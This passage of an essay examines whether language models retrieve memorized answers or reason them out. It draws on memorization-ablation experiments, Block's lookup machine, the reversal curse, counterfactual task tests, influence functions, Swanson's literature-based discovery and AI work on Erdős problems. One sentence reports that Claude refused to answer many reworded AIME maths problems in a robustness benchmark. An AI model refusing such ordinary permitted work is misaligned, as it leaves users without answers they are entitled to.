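Their method uses *curvature*, which measures how sharply the training penalty rises when the model's parameters change slightly in a particular direction. If a model has memorized a passage, some small change will stop it from reciting that passage, so the curvature for that passage is high in that direction. But each memorized passage depends on a different direction, and each direction matters to very little of the text, so these directions look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over millions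 of tokens. Directions that the model uses for all sorts of text stay curved in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the flattest directions from three of the model's 32 layers and compared the edited model with the original.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86% |
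| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could hardly recite anything but reasoned about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. One of the logic tests used an invented language whose rules were in the prompt, so the model couldn't have relied on anything from its training data. It also answered questions well when it was given the relevant text, which is what a cognitive core would have to do.

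The edit also harmed the model's mathematics, which is surprising because most people would class mathematics with logic. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized sums, or that it calculates with easily disrupted mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their edit would damage either one, so they can't tell which explains the error.

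The edit also removed only part of the model's knowledge. The model kept at least about three-quarters of its closed-book performance and recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before. It was much worse at rare facts, and its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. Its prediction of ordinary text also got worse, from about 4.25 bits per token to 4.5. The experiment mainly separates machinery that serves a few particular texts or tasks from machinery that the model uses everywhere. Rote recital clearly relies on the first kind and logic on the second, but many facts are general enough to survive along with the logic.

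### Reasoning with what one knows

The main objection to separating knowledge from intelligence is that experts' knowledge is part of how they reason. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the boards from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the positions came from real games, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master remembered many familiar arrangements, and recognizing them was a large part of playing well, so a clever person without that knowledge would play badly.

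Looking things up can't fully replace this, because people have to know roughly what they are looking for. In the 1980s the mathematician Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce an elliptic curve with very strange properties, which opened the way to the eventual proof. Until someone had made that connection, a search for work on Fermat's theorem wouldn't have returned a paper on elliptic curves. Frey could see it because he already knew both subjects. Choosing which earlier thinker to follow, which DeLong says is often the hard part, also depends on what a person already knows.

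Chollet can accept most of this. In his terms, the chess master has a great deal of skill, and the arrangements are the experience that produced it. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, which allows that skill is useful. The objection is more serious for Karpathy, because his small model has to work as well as a large one. It may manage when it lacks a single fact with an obvious name, such as a boiling point, because it can search for that. It will probably struggle when it lacks the knowledge that would have suggested an idea, because it would have no reason to search.

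For the precedent argument, this means that breadth of knowledge can contribute to capability even though the two are different. A library can hold books on elliptic curves and on Fermat's theorem for decades without anyone connecting the two subjects. A system that has absorbed both books and can reason at least has the material it would need to notice the connection.

### A tenth of the marks for knowledge

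Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades. The widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory distinguishes *fluid reasoning*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from *comprehension-knowledge*, which people build up by learning. Both are among several broad abilities that the theory places under a single factor of general intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based a test of AI on this theory in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). By their definition, an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at them. Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities.

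| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

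GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and only one of those points came from general knowledge. GPT-4 already had most of the available points for knowledge but none for on-the-spot reasoning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches this kind of reasoning to fluid reasoning in people. These scores are from 2025, and the later ARC results suggest that the best models would now do better on reasoning.

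The psychological theory doesn't dictate equal weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming a precise standard of comparison, but asks that the weighting and the adaptation of the tests be disclosed and judged separately from the theory. Chollet would probably object to more than the weights. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, he holds that general intelligence means solving any new task independently, not training for a wide range of tasks. A developer could raise several of the ten scores through such training.

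The standard of a well-educated adult also caps the score for knowledge. A model gets at most ten marks for it, whether it knows as much as one graduate or as much as every graduate in the country. The total therefore can't register superhuman breadth, and a model could reach 100 per cent only by doing well at the nine other abilities. The zero for long-term memory storage may be the hardest of these scores to improve by adding knowledge in training, because the test measures whether a system can keep what it learns afterwards. A model that works out the rules of a new game and loses them when the conversation ends has to learn the game again the next day.

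## Whether answers are looked up or worked out

A program that has stored the right move for every possible hand of cards can win without working anything out. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined the same trick for conversation. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha might have said. The finished machine is very simple:

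1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces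 it.

The Chinese room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), often comes up alongside Block's machine. Searle imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. In one sample story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but by following the rules Searle finds the right symbols to answer that question and passes them out without understanding a word. The best-known objection is that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

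The room is a much worse model of a library than Block's machine. Its rules produce answers to questions that the story leaves open, so the room works things out, even though the man following them doesn't understand the questions. Searle grants that its answers could be as good as a native speaker's, and his argument is about understanding rather than capability. The claim that a language model has the same kind of breadth as a library depends on the model being more like Block's machine than the room.

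### Counting the sentences

Block's machine is far too big to build. He discussed this objection, using an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he only needed the machine to be logically possible. That was enough for his purpose of refuting a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't make the machine a plausible account of any real system.

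The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long such a machine could last in conversation. English carries about one bit per character, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. At a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute, conversation carries nearly 17 bits a second, and each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A table of M bits therefore lasts log₂(M) ÷ 16.7 seconds. In the supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), he applied this formula to generous amounts of storage. The first row below applies it to a large language model.

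| Storage | How long the table lasts |
|---|---|
| A trillion parameters of 16 bits each | 2.6 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| The whole universe, with one bit in the smallest volume physicists consider meaningful | 37 seconds |
| A universe ten times older | 37 seconds |

The universe's 37 seconds fall to 27 if signals have to cross the machine at the speed of light before it can reply.

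The training text is also far too small to contain most of what people might type. There are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible English strings of 100 characters, roughly the length of a sentence. A training text of 15 trillion tokens has only about 10¹³ places where such a string could start, so it contains at most about one in 10¹⁷ of them.

People don't choose their questions at random, though. Thousands of them ask how long to boil an egg, so a table of common questions would cover much more of what they type than the count suggests. A fair test therefore has to include unusual questions. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) shows how quickly random sampling exposes a table. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in more than three-quarters of 1,000 drawn at random is about one in 10²⁷.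 A machine of realistic size that passes must be able to produce replies it hasn't stored.

Block also suggested a smaller design that combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. The program looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" A language model could be an enormous version of this, with stored fragments of text and tricks for joining them. We can't rule this out by counting the sentences a model can produce, because a modest number of fragments can form an astronomical number of sentences. Researchers have looked for signs of this joining mainly in the mistakes that models make.

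### Facts that work in only one direction

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often can't reverse a fact in this way, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. For facts with the description first in training, the model supplied the name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but supplied the description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. For facts with the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one when given the description. Bigger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

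When GPT-4 was asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it got 79 per cent of them right. When it was given a parent and asked to name the celebrity, it was right only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given only her name.

The training method explains much of this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the training penalty does not depend on the probability of A after B, so the model learns something like a memorized line that it can recite only from the beginning.

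This is some of the best evidence that models store particular strings of words, but it doesn't make them much like libraries. A search engine finds the sentence about Mary Lee Pfeiffer and her son, Tom Cruise, as easily from her name as from his, and the model's store is worse in this respect. Its reasoning seems to be fine, because GPT-4 easily reversed "A is B" when the sentence was in its context.

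More text of the same sort doesn't cure the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explained that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. They got much better results by also training on reversed text with names left intact. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found no such problem in BERT, an older Google model that reads in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversals from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing only the training data. So the curse isn't a fixed limit on models that predict the next token.

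### Two facts in one answer

To answer "Who taught A's father?", a model needs to know that A's father is B and that B's teacher was C. B is the *bridge* between the two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research in which models often failed such questions even when they could answer both halves. Some of the researchers examined the models' internals and found that the models had identified the bridge but hadn't used it.

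A likely reason is that a model runs each token through a fixed sequence of layers. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work which found that, in successful cases, early layers identify the bridge and later layers find the second fact. If the bridge is identified too late, the layers that could have supplied the second fact have already run. The model can avoid this by writing "A's father is B" before it answers. B, the bridge, is then in the context, and the model can start again from the first layer with only one fact to find.

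Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built this second start into the network. They invented a set of facts and tested models on questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen's design, Baton, runs through its layers twice and gives the bridge to the second pass as if it were a word in the text. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly when the training covered only the answers. But when they trained Baton on every token, as developers do with real models, its accuracy rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts.

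These failures show that a model doesn't automatically combine two facts just because both are stored in its parameters. But the failures occurred when models answered immediately, and many of today's models write out long working first. Models can also learn to do both steps without writing them out, but *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that this takes a great deal of training data.

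*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a model working out an answer in steps. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". To trace the steps, the researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, whose units often correspond to recognizable concepts. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to make "Austin" likely.

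A trace like this could be misleading, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the activity for Texas and inserting activity for California from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". If "Austin" had come only from a stored link with Dallas, changing the state would have made no difference. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two steps. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so many other answers could come mostly from shortcuts.

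Google's open model Gemma-2-27B provides similar evidence. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), researchers gave it pairs of items connected by an unstated third item, such as a city and the capital of its country, which are connected by the country. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model completed new pairs with high accuracy and formed an internal representation of the third item. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews other cases in which a model's internal activity carries information about the answer before its written reasoning reaches it. Nobody has shown that models usually work this way, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is still unclear whether they answer such questions step by step or store the combined relation.

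### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 27 + 62 is 100, not 89 as in base 10. A person who understands carrying can do the sum in either base, though a little more slowly in base 9, while somebody who has memorized sums can do it only in base 10.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered eleven tasks in this way, keeping the method and changing a rule. In one, a made-up programming language was identical to Python except that it counted the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. These are some of GPT-4's scores when it wrote out its steps:

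| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Work out what a short program prints | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal (bishops and knights swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | 100% | 61% |
| Say whether a conclusion follows (premises contrary to common sense) | 98.8% | 82.7% |

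Guessing would give 50 per cent on the chess question, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there. It had mostly understood the instructions, since it could usually say which number comes next in base 9 and always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped chess pieces.

The arithmetic scores rose a lot when Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. One example raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60.2 to 97.3 per cent, and sixteen raised its score in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. A fixed table of base-10 sums wouldn't improve like that. GPT-4 apparently had a usable method for carrying but strongly tended to apply it in base 10. Wu and colleagues also concluded that the models had some general skill but often fell back on narrower procedures.

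Small models still look up answers they should work out. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained on problems with checkable answers. When the questions contained rules that contradicted the facts, the score of a model with seven billion parameters fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent. In its written working, the model recited the facts instead of applying the rule.

Larger models have done better, though not on everything. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, rewritten in 13 ways that changed the structure of the text but not its meaning. All five open models did worse on the rewritten problems. The leading closed models mostly stayed about as accurate, except for Claude, which refused to answer many of them.

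The tests in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) were harder because they made models reason backwards. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and prints 12 when the input is 5. To work out what it would have printed for 6, the model first has to infer that the hidden number is 7. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect when it only had to run a program with a changed value, but it got fewer than half of the backward problems right. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the extra step more than recitation, since a system that works out its answers can still be bad at one kind of reasoning.

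How much a model writes down also matters. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) trained models to record their intermediate results at shorter or longer intervals, and then tampered with the operations. The models that recorded results least often were least affected by the tampering, and the paper concluded that they had recognized the type of problem instead of following the steps. The same model may therefore look an answer up when it has to be brief and work it out when it has room to write more.

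### Which documents an answer draws on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the question from the training text. The obvious way to measure what a document contributed to an answer is to train the model again without it, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They used an estimate instead:

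influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how the penalty on document x changes with the parameters, and so which way training on x pushes them. H, the curvature of the penalty, converts that push into an estimated change in the finished model. ∇f measures how that change would affect the log-probability of the answer. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

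They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and five million documents from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. A few documents that contain the answer should have a large influence if a model retrieves its answers. If it applies a method, many documents should each have a small influence, and the same ones should help with a given type of problem whatever numbers it uses.

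The two kinds of question did come out differently:

- **Factual questions.** The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger one's. Each question drew on largely different documents.
- **Mathematical questions.** The answer almost never appeared among the 500, even when it was somewhere in the five million. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, and the top documents for those problems often contained a formula or some code for finding a slope.

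This is strong evidence that models don't only look up sums, but the mathematics was simple, and Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models already got right at least 80 per cent of the time. The five million documents were a small sample of the training text, so some influential ones are probably missing. Influence was also shared only between problems of the same type, so the study doesn't show that what a model learns about slopes helps it with anything else.

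Even arithmetic involves some looking up. When Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the total and another that used a stored fact, that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5. Together these gave 95. Children do something similar when they learn 6 + 9 = 15 by heart and use it in longer sums. All calculation starts from something stored, so it helps to ask how big the stored pieces are. Block's machine stores whole conversations, while the pieces in this sum are only pairs of digits. A system that can combine those pairs correctly is doing arithmetic.

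A model can also pick up a fact that no document states. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 on sentences that gave the distances between known cities and a city named only by a code number. The city was Paris, but no sentence said so. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without any of the training sentences in its context and without writing out any working. In other experiments, models trained on single coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them. The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

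The training penalty for poor predictions probably explains why models can do this and yet can't reverse a sentence. Treating the code number as another name for Paris improves the prediction of every distance in the training set at once, so training reinforces it. Being able to say "A" after "B" improves no predictions if "A" always comes before "B" in the text. Whether a model connects facts in its training text seems to depend less on how simple the inference is than on whether it helps the model predict that text.

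### Answering from the context

In much of their everyday use, models answer questions about something that wasn't in the training text at all. It might be a program somebody wrote this morning, the rules of an invented game or a patient's notes. Suppose a doctor has these notes:

- The patient has taken warfarin for years.
- On Friday she started co-trimoxazole for a urinary infection.
- Since the following Tuesday she has had nosebleeds every day.

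Warfarin slows blood clotting, and co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, slows the body's removal of warfarin. The doctor wants to know why the patient's nose is bleeding.

A *search engine* will find pages about the two drugs if the doctor types in their names. The doctor has to pick the right words out of the notes, read the pages and decide whether they apply to this patient. An *encyclopedia* has an article on warfarin, probably with a list of drugs that strengthen it, but the doctor has to think to look there and notice that the antibiotic is on the list. A *language model* with the notes in its context can reply that the antibiotic has probably strengthened the warfarin and that the patient needs a clotting test soon. This conclusion is synthesis because it combines a fact about the drugs from the training text with dates from the notes, and neither source contained it.

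Now suppose the patient began taking the antibiotic on Wednesday, the day after the first nosebleed. The right answer changes, because the antibiotic can't have started the bleeding, though it could make it worse. The search engine's pages and the encyclopedia's article stay the same. A model that only reproduces the usual account of these drugs will still give the antibiotic as the cause.

Models don't always use their context well. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave models premises like "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal", and found that they tended to guess when the prompt also contained irrelevant premises. The team then trained a tiny three-layer network on the same type of problem. It guessed for a long time, then quite suddenly learned to ignore the irrelevant premises and reached 100 per cent accuracy. So a network that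 seems to be only guessing can later learn a method that works.

Skill with supplied text also differs from breadth, and training can increase one while reducing the other. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models from the Qwen3 family on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents placed before each question. Models trained with more relevant documents later did better when given helpful documents but worse when given none, and they were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. When the context reliably contains the information, training does less to make the model store it. For the doctor, such training could be useful if the notes are right but dangerous if they contain a mistake.

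### What would separate the two readings

Everything a language model writes is a sample, whether it is right or wrong. Someone who holds the library view can say that, on Shalizi's account, the answer about the nosebleeds is still a sample from smoothed text, but that doesn't explain where the probabilities came from.

The reply becomes a real claim if it means that the probabilities come from blending passages that resemble the prompt. It then predicts different observations from the claim that the model works the answer out:

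| Test | Blending similar passages | Working it out |
|---|---|---|
| Give a rare version of a familiar task with the same number of steps | Accuracy falls a long way | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Look at the wrong answers | They are right for the familiar version, such as 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9 | They come from a slip in one step |
| Change an intermediate step inside the model | The answer stays the same | The answer changes to match |

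On the first test, GPT-4's results in 2023 fell somewhere between the "looked up" and "worked out" columns. On the third test, swapping Texas for California suggested that the answer was worked out, at least for that question.

The most useful test for the nosebleed example would be a large set of paired cases like the two versions of the notes, in which one changed detail makes the familiar answer wrong. A model would get credit only for answering both versions correctly. A model that always gave the familiar answer would get half of the individual cases right but score zero on the pairs.

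*MemoReason* (2026) comes fairly close to this. It replaced the people, places and other named things in documents with invented ones, and tested how well nine models reasoned about both versions. When the replacements changed the correct answer, all nine did worse on the invented version. Six were clearly worse on arithmetic questions, by 4.7 to 7.2 per cent, and five did worse on questions about time, by 4.4 to 15.6 per cent. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine were clearly worse overall. Familiar material therefore helps models to reason, as it helps people, but these losses are far smaller than we would expect if the models were mainly repeating familiar answers.

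## Whether models connect stored knowledge into new results

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that apparently nobody had linked before. Papers on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids makes blood less viscous. Papers on Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold, reported that some patients have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. He used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for cases like this, where the evidence has all been published but no document states the conclusion.

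A language model can learn from both groups of papers and store what it learns in the same parameters. If its breadth contributes to its capability, we should expect it to find connections like this one.

### Fish oil and magnesium

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe a method for finding more of these cases. They call the two subjects A and C and whatever links them B. Here A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's disease. With the help of their software, a researcher goes through these steps:

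1. Choose a medical problem, C, and collect the titles of papers about it from MEDLINE, a database that then had eight million records.
2. Choose a possible partner, A, and collect the titles of papers about that. The software can suggest candidates.
3. List the words that appear in both sets of titles, leaving out about 5,000 that are too common or vague to help. The remaining words are possible Bs.
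4. Check the citations. If the two sets of papers don't cite each other, and other papers don't cite them together, it is likely that nobody has considered them side by side.
5. Read the papers and decide whether the chain from A to C makes medical sense.

The chain has the same form as "Who taught A's father?", the type of question that models often answered incorrectly even when they had stored both facts needed. But it supports its conclusion less strongly than a chain of facts does, because A may affect B and B may affect C without A having any useful effect on C. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore offered their chains only as hypotheses to test.

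The fish-oil hypothesis did fairly well in a controlled trial of 32 patients, which researchers at Albany Medical College reported in April 1988. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), which published the results, shows that the median time before an attack began in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks of fish oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another illness, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another illness didn't benefit.

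This was a small trial, and fish oil hasn't become a standard treatment. The Albany researchers may have had the idea independently, since they justified the trial by what the fatty acids do to blood vessels. Swanson's second prediction has more support. He found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported that people with migraine had low magnesium or improved when they took supplements.

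These cases support premise 2 of the precedent argument, that a library's breadth isn't capability. The library held all the information needed for the fish-oil hypothesis, but no one formed it until Swanson read the papers. His software changed little, because it only listed shared words, and someone with medical knowledge still had to recognise which ones mattered.

### Patel's question

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorized so much hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure, which is roughly Swanson's method.

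The economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*. He had answered in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure and reported that Dwarkesh Patel had still not heard a good answer.

The essayist Gwern offered one in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). With its parameters fixed, a model can't learn from its own attempts. Gwern compared it to a person with amnesia, and knew of nobody with that condition who had produced a major new idea. People also go on thinking in the background, which is why an idea can come to them in the shower, whereas a model runs only when someone gives it a task. Gwern proposed a *daydreaming loop* to fill this gap:

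1. A program picks two stored ideas at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system stores the best results, which it can then combine with other ideas.

Cost is the obvious obstacle. MEDLINE's eight million records formed about 32 trillion pairs, and checking them all at one cent each would have cost $320 billion. Gwern's loop would only sample the pairs rather than check them all, but Gwern guessed it might still make a system up to 20 times as expensive to run. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, so Gwern expected such systems to be used mainly for research and for producing training data.

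In his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described what models do as "manifold filling", meaning that they fill the gaps between things people already know. He argued that this makes them very good students, but that major advances come from people who question what textbooks treat as settled, as Copernicus did.

Wolf may be right about Copernicus, but filling gaps is important work too. Swanson's hypothesis only connected things that people already knew, yet it was new and worth testing. Patel had asked for that sort of discovery, not a scientific revolution.

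### Ten problems that people had already solved

Mathematics offers a cleaner test than medicine because checking a proof doesn't require recruiting patients. Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and often offered cash for solutions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. The site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared.

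In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

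Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that Bloom, who runs a site listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The OpenAI researchers withdrew the claim.

The searches were still useful. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose writer hadn't known that it solved an Erdős problem. A search for Erdős's name or the wording of his question could easily miss such a remark, but a model can match the remark to the question by meaning. This fits the library view very well, since the model acted as an excellent catalogue.

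By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved". Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search, but in many cases models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human help.

### How Tao sorts the results

These kinds of help are hard to tell apart. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. It was the second time Barreto had made this mistake, which he called "quite gut-wrenching" in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

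Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates literature searches from proofs, and it records whether anyone has found the same or a similar result in older work. By these distinctions, some of the best-known early cases look like this:

| What the AI did | Example |
|---|---|
| Found an existing solution | Problem 1089, in the 1981 paper |
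| Proved something that was already known | Problem 333, which Erdős had settled |
| Proved something new with existing methods | Problem 728, in January 2026 |
| Proved something new in a different way | Problem 281, also in January 2026 |

Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously", though people had located similar results with similar proofs. For problem 281, he knew of earlier proofs that could have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro but judged its proof "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

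Tao places solutions on a spectrum by how much they rely on earlier work, from copying a solution in the training text to combining known results in a way that counts as proper research. Specialists may need months to decide where a particular proof falls on that spectrum.

Tao also warned that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by several orders of magnitude, The Decoder reported. Mathematicians may have spent little time on a problem that has been open for fifty years, and many of the early successes were on problems that hardly anyone had tried.

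### A short proof and an unexpected counterexample

That explanation doesn't work for problem 1196, which specialists had worked on for about 60 years. It asks about *primitive sets*, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Price, who had studied some mathematics at college but left without a degree, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), mathematicians had always started from Erdős's probabilistic approach. The model used a different approach, and its proof took less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a specialist at Stanford, said the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for God's collection of perfect proofs.

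Cowen's quip that nobody had asked fits this case fairly well, as does Barreto and Price's experience with GPT-5.2. It had made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. The effect may come from learning from text, since most of what people write about an open problem doesn't end in a solution.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a more important result, on a question from 1946. Given n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the number can't exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

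It did so with algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

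This is the closest match to what Patel asked for. Mathematicians knew the geometry and the number theory but hadn't combined them, much as nobody had linked fish oil to Raynaud's. Besides pointing to the connection, the model had to build a construction that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called "intimidating".

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

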